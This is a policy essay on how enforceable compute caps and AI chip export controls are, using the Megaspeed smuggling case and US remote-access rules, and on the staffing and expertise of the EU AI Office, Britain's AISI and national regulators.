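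## How enforceable are compute caps and chip export controls?

People who doubt governments' judgement treat compute caps and chip export controls as easy to enforce, because officials mostly have to count chips or computation. So far this view can be tested only on export controls, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, while no government has put a compute cap into force.

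### Why compute looks governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the usual argument for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute comes from physical machines. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town, so outsiders can detect it. Compute is also excludable, because sellers can refuse particular buyers, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most advanced AI chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them.

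Chip controls are easiest to enforce when the chips leave the factory. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, so the supply chain soon grows from one designer to hundreds of sellers. A server holding eight chips fits in the back of a van. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not who is renting the chips inside.

A cap on giant training runs would benefit from these properties because the runs it forbids are enormous. An export control has to track each chip for years after its sale, as it is resold or rented to new users. The two rules therefore pose quite different enforcement problems, though sceptics of complex regulation tend to group them together.

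### Checking a compute cap

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is the most detailed proposal for a cap. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A limit of 10²³ would apply to further training of an existing model. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to declare it and move it to a facility that inspectors could monitor.

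This is a low limit. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and the largest training runs since have used more than a hundred times what the treaty would allow.

The exemption for small clusters is easy to defend if each cluster works alone. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 16 of them, doing useful work 40% of the time, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But a hundred hidden clusters of that size, working together with no loss of efficiency, would need only 18 days. Slow connections between distant sites make this inefficient, and nobody has publicly trained a frontier model that way, but in 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a smaller one, with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. By the standard approximation, that took 6 × 10²² operations, which is already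 within the range that MIRI wants to monitor.

Large clusters are hard to monitor because they compute so quickly. A site with 100,000 such chips could pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so monthly chip counts would not show whether it had done so. The same chips can also serve customers all day and train a forbidden model at night. Inspectors would need continuous evidence of what the chips were doing, such as network traffic, power use, or logs of the work that they could partly rerun. Interpreting that evidence takes specialists, and the operator has an incentive to make it confusing.

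Only parts of the checking system that a cap would need exist today.

| Way of checking | What it could show | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it is | No international registry; companies hold their own sales records |
| Inspection of data centres | Whether declared chips are present | US officials visit some foreign buyers, with the host government's cooperation; nobody inspects for a cap |
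| Reports by cloud providers | Who is renting large amounts of compute | The US proposed a duty to report foreign customers' large training runs in 2024, but had not completed it when the government changed; newer export rules require some customer checks |
| Mechanisms in chips | Where a chip is, or what it is being used for | Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025; chips that reliably limit or certify training remain a research project |

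The closest any government has come to a compute cap was a limit on chip imports. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 by the outgoing Biden administration's export control agency, BIS, limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy from American companies without special approval. The ceiling was 790 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so each country could have bought roughly 50,000 of them. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The episode shows how quickly a new government can drop such a ceiling, but not whether BIS could have enforced it.

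A rule published in the Federal Register (2026) in January set a narrower quantity limit. It let companies apply to sell some advanced chips to China, provided that shipments of a product there came to no more than 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. An official can check that limit with simple division, but the exporter also had to show that the sales would not divert factory capacity from American users, and that the Chinese buyer would screen its own customers to stop unauthorised remote use. To check the claim about factory capacity, an official has to work out what a chip factory would have made without the Chinese order.

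### Thresholds and what erodes them

Governments have mostly used training compute to decide which AI developers have legal duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, though it may argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53 and New York's similar law set the threshold at 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the strongest model of early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the European threshold originally picked out only the most capable models.

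A fixed threshold for training compute will soon cover far more models than it does now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶. A regulator who planned to read a handful of safety reports a year could end up with a backlog, much of it about models that are no longer among the most capable.

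Better algorithms make compute caps less effective by letting capable models stay under the threshold. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 halvings, so at the central rate, performance that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require only 10²⁵ in a little over two years, or in nearly four at the slow end of the range.

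*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) suggests that small developers benefit less from better algorithms than this implies. The researchers tested major improvements one at a time on small models and looked up estimates for the rest. Together these explained less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, where Ho and colleagues' method implied 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from advances whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, the biggest developers gain most, and a threshold would weaken more slowly for small ones than the eight-month figure implies.

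Developers can also use compute after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and longer work often gives better answers. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 500 billion parameters uses 10¹⁵ operations to write a thousand tokens and 10¹⁸ to write a million. What a deployed system can do therefore depends partly on how much its user is prepared to pay. None of this compute counts towards a training threshold. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), points out that training compute becomes a worse guide to a deployed system's abilities if progress comes increasingly from running models for longer.

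The third leak is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, produced mainly with its much larger R1. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained the same model by trial and error. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per example, one pass through the examples took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Including the small model's original training, the total was about 3.5 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold.

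Distillation can also weaken export controls, since a company without enough chips can train its model on answers bought from a company that has them, and customs officers would not see the transfer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Officials can count operations as accurately as before, but each of these trends makes the count a poorer measure of danger. A reporting threshold can still work for a while, because an error means an unnecessary report or a missing one. The problem is more serious for a cap, which governments would have to keep lowering. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, then in two years a developer could stay within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations and train a model that would take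 8 × 10²⁴ today.

### The agency that enforces chip controls

BIS writes the US export rules, decides licence applications and investigates breaches, for machine tools and aircraft parts as well as AI chips. Congress gave it $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025. A Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reported in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, the region many smuggled chips appeared to pass through.

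These officers carry out end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. Each check needs the host government's cooperation and shows only what was in the building that day.

Staff shortages have slowed the writing of rules too. In April 2025 the White House put on hold a plan to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay just inside the limits. Two unnamed sources in KIOS's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025) said the controls were ready, and one said the reversal came after Nvidia promised new investment in American data centres. A third source blamed earlier delays partly on a lack of staff at BIS, whose most senior export control expert had left that winter along with other veterans. The government still imposed a licence requirement on the H20 within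 days, then said in July that it would grant licences. Thin staffing may explain why the restriction came late, but officials above BIS made the decisions to change course.

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. CNAS put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, a more than fivefold range. Wide ranges are appropriate because smugglers try to hide what they do, but they leave the count very uncertain for rules that are supposed to require only counting.

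For a large illegal export, BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, and prosecutors can seek up to 20 years in prison. Suppose a trader buys $100 million of servers and resells them in China at a 50% markup. The trader gains $50 million and risks a $200 million fine, so on Becker's reasoning the fine deters only if the chance of paying it exceeds 25%. A shell company with no assets may never pay, in which case deterrence depends mostly on the threat of prison.

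On 17 November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, defended their record in a joint statement. They said that under President Trump, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, and Commerce had raised monetary penalties in export cases to eighteen times their level under Biden. The statement gives no figures to support the second claim. In 2023, under Biden, the disk drive maker Seagate alone agreed to pay BIS $300 million, so an eighteen-fold rise in total fines would mean at least $5.4 billion. The departments were presumably comparing something else, perhaps a yearly average or a shorter period. The charges are better evidence of activity, though 17 defendants is few compared with even the lowest smuggling estimates.

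### Megaspeed

The same joint statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that has become the best-documented test of BIS's enforcement. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports, citing a New York Times investigation, that the company emerged in 2023 from the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm, and committed to buy about $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. According to later records, it bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers, and nobody has proved any. Serving Chinese customers from a data centre abroad wasn't in itself a crime.

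The official account begins in 2024, when Commerce opened an investigation after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. BIS appears to have handled the case competently up to this point.

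What happened next is disputed. In August 2025 Nvidia asked Commerce investigators for a meeting and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had said it could communicate with them. Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* reports that a Commerce official confirmed this to Reuters. The investigators declined. The New York Times reported that Kessler then told them to continue and follow the rules strictly, and that the Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work and hand over the case. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which summarises that report, cautions that this sequence does not show that Nvidia's approach caused the transfer.

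Unnamed sources in Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* say that BIS staff had to send all requests involving Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval before contacting the company, and could not mention Megaspeed in outside communications. They also say that the Justice Department asked for the pause in the probe in late 2025, and that BIS made no further progress although it had enough evidence to proceed.

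Prosecutors can have good reasons for asking another agency to stand back, because a parallel case may alert suspects or spoil evidence. But BIS could put Megaspeed on the Entity List without a conviction. Companies on this trade blacklist need a licence to receive American goods and are usually refused one. The government needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company threatens US security or foreign policy interests.

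Megaspeed had not been listed, and it continued to import chips. Malaysian trade records show that it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's "no sell" decision. The shipment was worth about four times BIS's annual budget at the time. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the decision had covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. According to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, the departments had not answered.

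Outsiders could not be sure how many chips Megaspeed should have had. Nvidia had told the government that its inspections of Megaspeed's data centres found the hardware in place. Bloomberg compared this with trade records and concluded that the inventory calculations had missed about 50,000 chips sold through Nvidia's hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected further warehouses that held the missing equipment, but declined to say how many chips it found there. A chip registry would have helped, because without one BIS was relying on the seller's count, which had missed sales made through its partners.

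In mid-November 2026, press coverage of Megaspeed's links to Nvidia turned the case into a political scandal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the company blacklisted for months and that the decision lay with Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The joint statement four days later mentioned neither the pause nor the Entity List. On 23 November, Commerce listed Megaspeed and six companies linked to it (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

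Experts then disagreed about what the listing would do. Commerce had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. McGuire argued that this made the listing almost useless against chips manufactured in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so the gap concerns weaker chips. The second reading seems more persuasive, but the disagreement suggests that a defendant's lawyers could also dispute whether a blacklist entry blocks a purchase.

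### How renting turned a hardware rule into a judgement

Megaspeed's customers showed that a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, because nothing physical reached the customer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes how this interpretation left data centres free to serve customers who could not have imported the machines.

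In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban applied to renting the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand meanwhile became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips.

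BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 to close the gap, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. That is roughly 760 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and ten years to reach 10²⁶, so BIS set the threshold well below what a frontier developer needs.

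Although the limit is a number, whether a transaction exceeds it depends mostly on facts that can't be counted. Suppose a supplier sells 600 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia and 300 to one in Thailand, and both sites rent all their chips to the same Chinese company. Each site is under the limit, at 9.5 and 4.7 million TPP, but together they provide 14.2 million, which is over it. The rule adds the sites together if they are "linked", and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this includes sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. An official would have to examine how data centres in two foreign countries run their networks and decide whether they count as one.

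Ownership can also be hard to trace, because a customer registered in Singapore may have a Chinese ultimate parent behind several layers of holding companies. The rule also covers a customer with no Chinese owner if it uses the rented chips to train or provide models for a restricted company. According to MeriTalk, computing used only for certain commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the parties report it, so officials must sometimes find out what software the chips are running. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule when a data centre changes how it uses them.

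BIS must also establish what the supplier knew. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid it by refusing to look. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers. Katten advises that if a data centre won't answer, the law presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use, whereas Jones Day describes the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve. The difference could decide a court case, because a presumption would require the supplier to explain itself, while a warning sign would leave BIS to show that the supplier's follow-up was inadequate.

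BIS's legal authority is open to challenge too. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. Congress didn't pass the bill, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS appears to claim those powers anyway in its new rule. BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A company that relied on the earlier advice would have a strong argument that nobody had told it this was illegal.

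One part of the rule requires companies to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS chose these countries because of the risk of diversion. Officials can apply this requirement by checking the shipping address and the buyer's ownership, and it would have covered Megaspeed's Malaysian imports without anyone having to prove intent. But it also burdens every honest local company that wants to build a data centre, and BIS has to decide each application. Smugglers can also try to route chips through countries that aren't on the list.

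The precise half of the rule requires many staff who understand corporate ownership and network engineering. BIS has passed some of this work to exporters, who must question their customers and keep records. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) finds that Commerce is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, so exporters may have to interpret a 132-page rule with less help than before.

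### Ignorance, staffing and politics

The range of the smuggling estimates and the 50,000 uncounted chips both reflect missing information. More money, a registry or location software would help with both problems. This information is easier to get than knowledge of whether a model is safe, because it already exists and somebody in the supply chain usually has it.

Posting only one officer to Southeast Asia was a staffing failure. The government let billions of dollars of controlled chips into the region and did not try very hard to enforce its rule there. With rented chips, the problem was mostly that BIS lacked the legal power to close the gap. It had known since 2009 what its own interpretation allowed, and it wanted Congress to change the law.

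Staffing explains much less of the Megaspeed case. BIS had the people to find the company, inspect it and interview its chief executive in the summer of 2025. It then took 17 months to list it, and it acted within two weeks of the story becoming front-page news. Commerce has announced no new evidence that would account for the timing. Nor was Megaspeed a lone exception, since Commerce had added nobody at all to the Entity List since October 2025. (Some of CBS's sources put the gap at 18 months, which doesn't fit that date.)

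In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026), four unnamed current and former officials said that dozens of investigations involving Nvidia's chips had almost stopped in 2025. They blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler, and one said that 50 or 60 cases had shrunk after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A spokesman for Lutnick called the allegations of interference "completely false", and BIS says that it enforces the rules aggressively and by the book. House Democrats are also investigating whether the financial interests of Lutnick's family affected the case. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* notes that none of the congressional inquiries has established improper influence.

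BIS's announcement of the November rule is one piece of evidence for a political split. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and agencies seldom disclaim their own regulations. WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule at all. If so, another part of the government wanted the gap closed more than the department with the legal power to close it did.

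A compute cap would be at least as exposed to this kind of pressure. It would forbid the largest projects of some of the world's richest companies, and one agency would probably decide whether a site was over the limit. Simple rules do make inaction easier to spot, since outsiders could check Nvidia's assurances against Malaysian trade records but could not check a disputed safety assessment in the same way. Even so, journalists did not spot the inaction until long after the chips had arrived.

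CBS's sources say that some frustrated investigators got around the obstruction by passing their leads to the FBI. One of those leads, they say, concerned Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. The Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion of Nvidia's chips. He denies the charges. If the account is right, the case went ahead because a second agency had the power to take it.

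## Do AI regulators have enough staff and expertise?

A shortage of staff explains little of the Megaspeed case, but it matters more where officials have to judge AI models, because few people can do that work and AI companies want to hire most of them. The European Union's AI Office has strong powers over frontier developers but only about 40 people to oversee the most capable models. Britain has a larger technical team, which has no powers over developers.

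### Who works at the AI Office

Only the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

Reports in 2026 put the staff of the European Commission's AI Office at anywhere from 35 to 145, mostly because they counted different groups. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. In early August, the Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) gave a Commission official's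 figure of about 145 for the whole office and a researcher's estimate of around 35 for those supervising the most powerful models.

These figures are reasonably consistent. The office has six units, including one for robotics and one for "AI for Societal Good", and *Regulating AI Agents* identifies only two, compliance and safety, as the likely enforcers of the rules on AI agents. So 145 is the staff of the whole office, of whom 35 to 40 work in the safety unit. The small remaining gap probably depends on whether the count includes managers and support staff.

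On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, AP reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. They probably won't all join the safety unit. The previous November, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office wanted 53 more people for new tasks. A Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) says 15 of the 53 could come from elsewhere in the Commission, which leaves 38.

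If the July posts are those 38, most of the recruits will supervise finished products. The new tasks cover AI systems, such as chatbots, whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of these tasks to 2 August 2026, so the new staff and the new work arrived together. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes 40 advertised contract posts in two of the office's units, which may largely be the same posts. The Commission hires slowly, so some of them may stay vacant for months.

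The EU's AI Office has grown quickly but has missed its own staffing targets. In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* reported that the Commission planned for more than 140 staff. That December the office had about 85, including some 30 working on the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to 160. In August 2026 it was still about 15 short of that.

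### How many people would be enough?

Most outside estimates of the staff needed are several times the current number. The think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models proposed 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the act, wanted over 200 in the compliance and safety units by the end of 2025.

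All of these figures come from people who want stronger enforcement, though the drafters of the code knew in detail what work it would create. A staffing target also depends heavily on how closely the office plans to check each model. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose the office supervises ten developers, each releasing three important models a year. It checks every model for four of the dangers that the Commission lists: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. That makes 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 assessments a year. If one person works 44 weeks a year, the office needs these numbers of specialists:

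| What the office does for each assessment | Weeks of one person's work | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's report and asks questions | 1 | 3 |
| Reruns the developer's most important tests | 6 | 16 |
| Designs and runs tests of its own | 20 | 55 |

On these assumptions, a unit of 40 staff could read everything and repeat the main tests, but it could not test every model independently. It would also have to review safety plans, follow up incidents and prepare cases that survive an appeal, and much of that work would require lawyers and investigators. A target of 160 staff looks excessive if the office mostly reads reports, but fairly modest if it tests models itself and takes companies to court.

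A cruder measure is the number of staff per company. *Regulating AI Agents* counts 24 developers that have signed the code of practice, so a safety unit of 40 has 1.7 people per signatory, and a unit of 36 has 1.5. This ratio is an imprecise guide to workload because some signatories have no model powerful enough to need close supervision, while Meta, which has refused to sign, still has to obey the law and may take more work to supervise than a company that cooperates.

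The ratio also leaves out how many models each company releases. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European compute threshold by the end of 2028, which would mean 2.6 to 7.7 models for each person in a unit of 40. Many of those models will be old by then and need little attention, but someone will have to decide which ones.

Staff also can't all do each other's jobs: a biologist can't stand in for a specialist in computer intrusion. If the AI Office spread 36 people evenly over the four dangers, each would get nine. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, employs 30 people and works almost entirely on what models can do when they act on their own. The comparison is rough, because METR also does research that a regulator could use, but it suggests that the AI Office's specialist teams are small.

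When a regulator has so few staff, choosing what to examine becomes a large part of the job. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission should not let headlines drive enforcement or spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control. A unit of 35 or 40 people that followed her advice would have even fewer people to work on each risk.

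### Why specialists are hard to hire

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. *Regulating AI Agents* compares base salaries for technical roles, converted to US dollars.

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior technical roles | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI, senior technical roles | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, roles such as research engineer | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies in Europe, senior technical roles | $241,000 to $422,000, some above $724,000 |

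The highest salary on the AI Office's scale is less than half the lowest in the companies' range. The public salaries come from official pay scales and job pages. The company figures are less reliable because they come from websites where employees report their own pay. They also leave out company shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

The table overstates the pay gap between the AI Office and AISI, because EU officials pay little tax. With invented tax rates of 15% in Brussels and 38% in London, an AI Office salary of $109,000 would leave about $93,000, and an AISI salary of $175,000 would leave about $109,000. The London salary would be 61% higher before tax but 17% higher after tax. No plausible tax advantage would close the pay gap between the AI Office and the developers.

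Some hiring obstacles are unrelated to money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that recruitment took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission hires only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance 27 nationalities. These constraints shrink a pool that is already small because many European specialists have moved to the United States or prefer to work in cities such as London and Paris.

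The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how long hiring can take. Applications closed in December 2024, but nine months later that post and the head of the safety unit's post were both still vacant. In the meantime, the office had helped to produce the code of practice, and the rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply. Politis reports that the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate has since become chief scientific adviser, which appears to be the same job.

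European regulators also compete with each other for staff. National governments and the EU need AI specialists at the same time, and at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

Security vetting further limits whom agencies can hire. Evaluators may handle an unreleased model, trade secrets or questions about biological weapons, so agencies need to check their backgrounds. These checks take time and are harder for applicants who have lived in several countries, as many AI researchers have.

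Hiring experts also creates conflicts of interest, because the people who best understand frontier models have usually worked for a frontier developer and may own its shares or hope to return. An agency can make recruits sell their shares, bar them from cases about a former employer, and make them wait before going back to the industry. Each of these rules makes the job less attractive. Because there are only a handful of large developers, barring someone from one company's cases also makes them substantially less useful to the agency. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that the British and American AI institutes sought people with experience at frontier companies and made recruiting them a performance target.

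### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is the best evidence that a government can acquire this expertise. Britain set it up in 2023 to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. It tests some frontier models before release and publishes many of its findings. Its staff grew from over 150 in December 2024 to about 250 by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people, and Virkkunen said most of them had technical backgrounds. AISI therefore has about two to four times as many technical staff working on frontier models as the unit does.

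The UK's AI Security Institute has also recruited senior people from the industry. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, went on to advise the prime minister. Recruits like these suggest that officials can know enough to question a developer.

Higher pay is part of the explanation, but only for AISI's technical staff. Its policy staff earn between $49,000 and $74,000, less than their counterparts at the AI Office can earn. The institute prioritized technical salaries, yet it still pays its senior technical staff less than METR's lowest rate for such roles. A government apparently doesn't have to match developers' offers to attract good people, provided the gap isn't too wide and the work is interesting.

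Pay alone can't explain AISI's growth, because AISI differed from the AI Office in Brussels in several other ways. AISI can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. Ministers freed it from much of the usual civil service procedure, and it started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. Nobody can tell from one case how much each difference contributed. The AI Office also attracted some strong technical recruits under worse conditions, including one from AISI.

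More funding lets a regulator run better tests as well as hire more testers. A study AISI published in March 2026 found that AI systems succeeded at cyber tasks more often when evaluators gave them a larger budget. An agency that can afford only short, cheap tests will therefore produce a reassuring report that underestimates what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

A regulator needs its own computing power to test AI models. AISI has priority access to Britain's national supercomputers. *Regulating AI Agents* found the AI Office's plans for obtaining computing power unclear, and warned that renting it from a commercial cloud company could be risky when tests involve sensitive data or a dangerous model. The Commission told the Council in a presentation that outside bodies assessing general-purpose AI will need large clusters of chips.

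AISI cannot compel anyone to hand over a model or document or to give an interview, and it cannot delay a release or fine a company that ignores its findings. Developers decide whether to hand over a model early, how long the testers get and how much they may see. AISI can publish bad results, which matters to a company that sells to banks and governments. But the developer could then offer less access next time, and AISI would have no legal way to prevent that.

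Giving AISI legal powers may make developers less frank with its testers, and company lawyers would probably sit in on more meetings. The institute would also need investigators and litigators, whose work is different from evaluating models. AISI has shown that a state can learn to measure dangerous abilities in AI models, but it has never had to prove that a company broke the law while the company contested every step.

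### National authorities and sector regulators

National authorities in the 27 member states are responsible for enforcing most of the AI Act's rules on particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. Their staffing was still unsettled when *Regulating AI Agents* reviewed it. A German draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 posts for the national body, about two and a half times the size of the AI Office's safety unit. The people in those posts would also run a help desk for companies and a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out new AI systems under official supervision.

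These extra duties can take up a lot of a small agency's time. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, writes that the act expects national governments to promote innovation, guide companies through the rules, supervise them and punish breaches. Sandboxes need many staff for each company they help. About 70% of member states had already run one for financial technology, and Ahern suggests that a lack of expertise, staff or money may explain why some of the others had not. The act required all 27 to set one up for AI by August 2026.

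National officials have to make difficult judgements before they can open a case. Experts examined 106 uses of AI and, for nearly 40% of them, could not say firmly whether the EU AI Act's strictest rules applied. A small country might have two or three people able to argue such a point with a large software company. The EU has since postponed the strictest rules to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives governments more time to hire.

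Britain has left AI to its existing regulators, at least 13 of which have some responsibility for it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that several of them told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that a lack of money was a bigger problem than a lack of legal powers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012. That was the minimum it needed at the time to carry out its legal duties, and the commission says the freeze amounts to a 35% cut. It would need about £26 million to restore its 2012 spending power, and more to hire people to examine algorithms.

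Regulators have an incentive to tell politicians that they need more money, but the budget figures support their claim. So does their reliance on complaints for much of their enforcement, because an applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn that there was anything to complain about.

Financial supervisors are usually better funded but report similar problems. In a worldwide survey of 148 of them, cited by S&P Global, 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models. These self-assessments may understate or exaggerate the weaknesses. But banking supervisors have spent decades examining complicated mathematical models, so agencies without that experience are unlikely to be better prepared.

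### The American record

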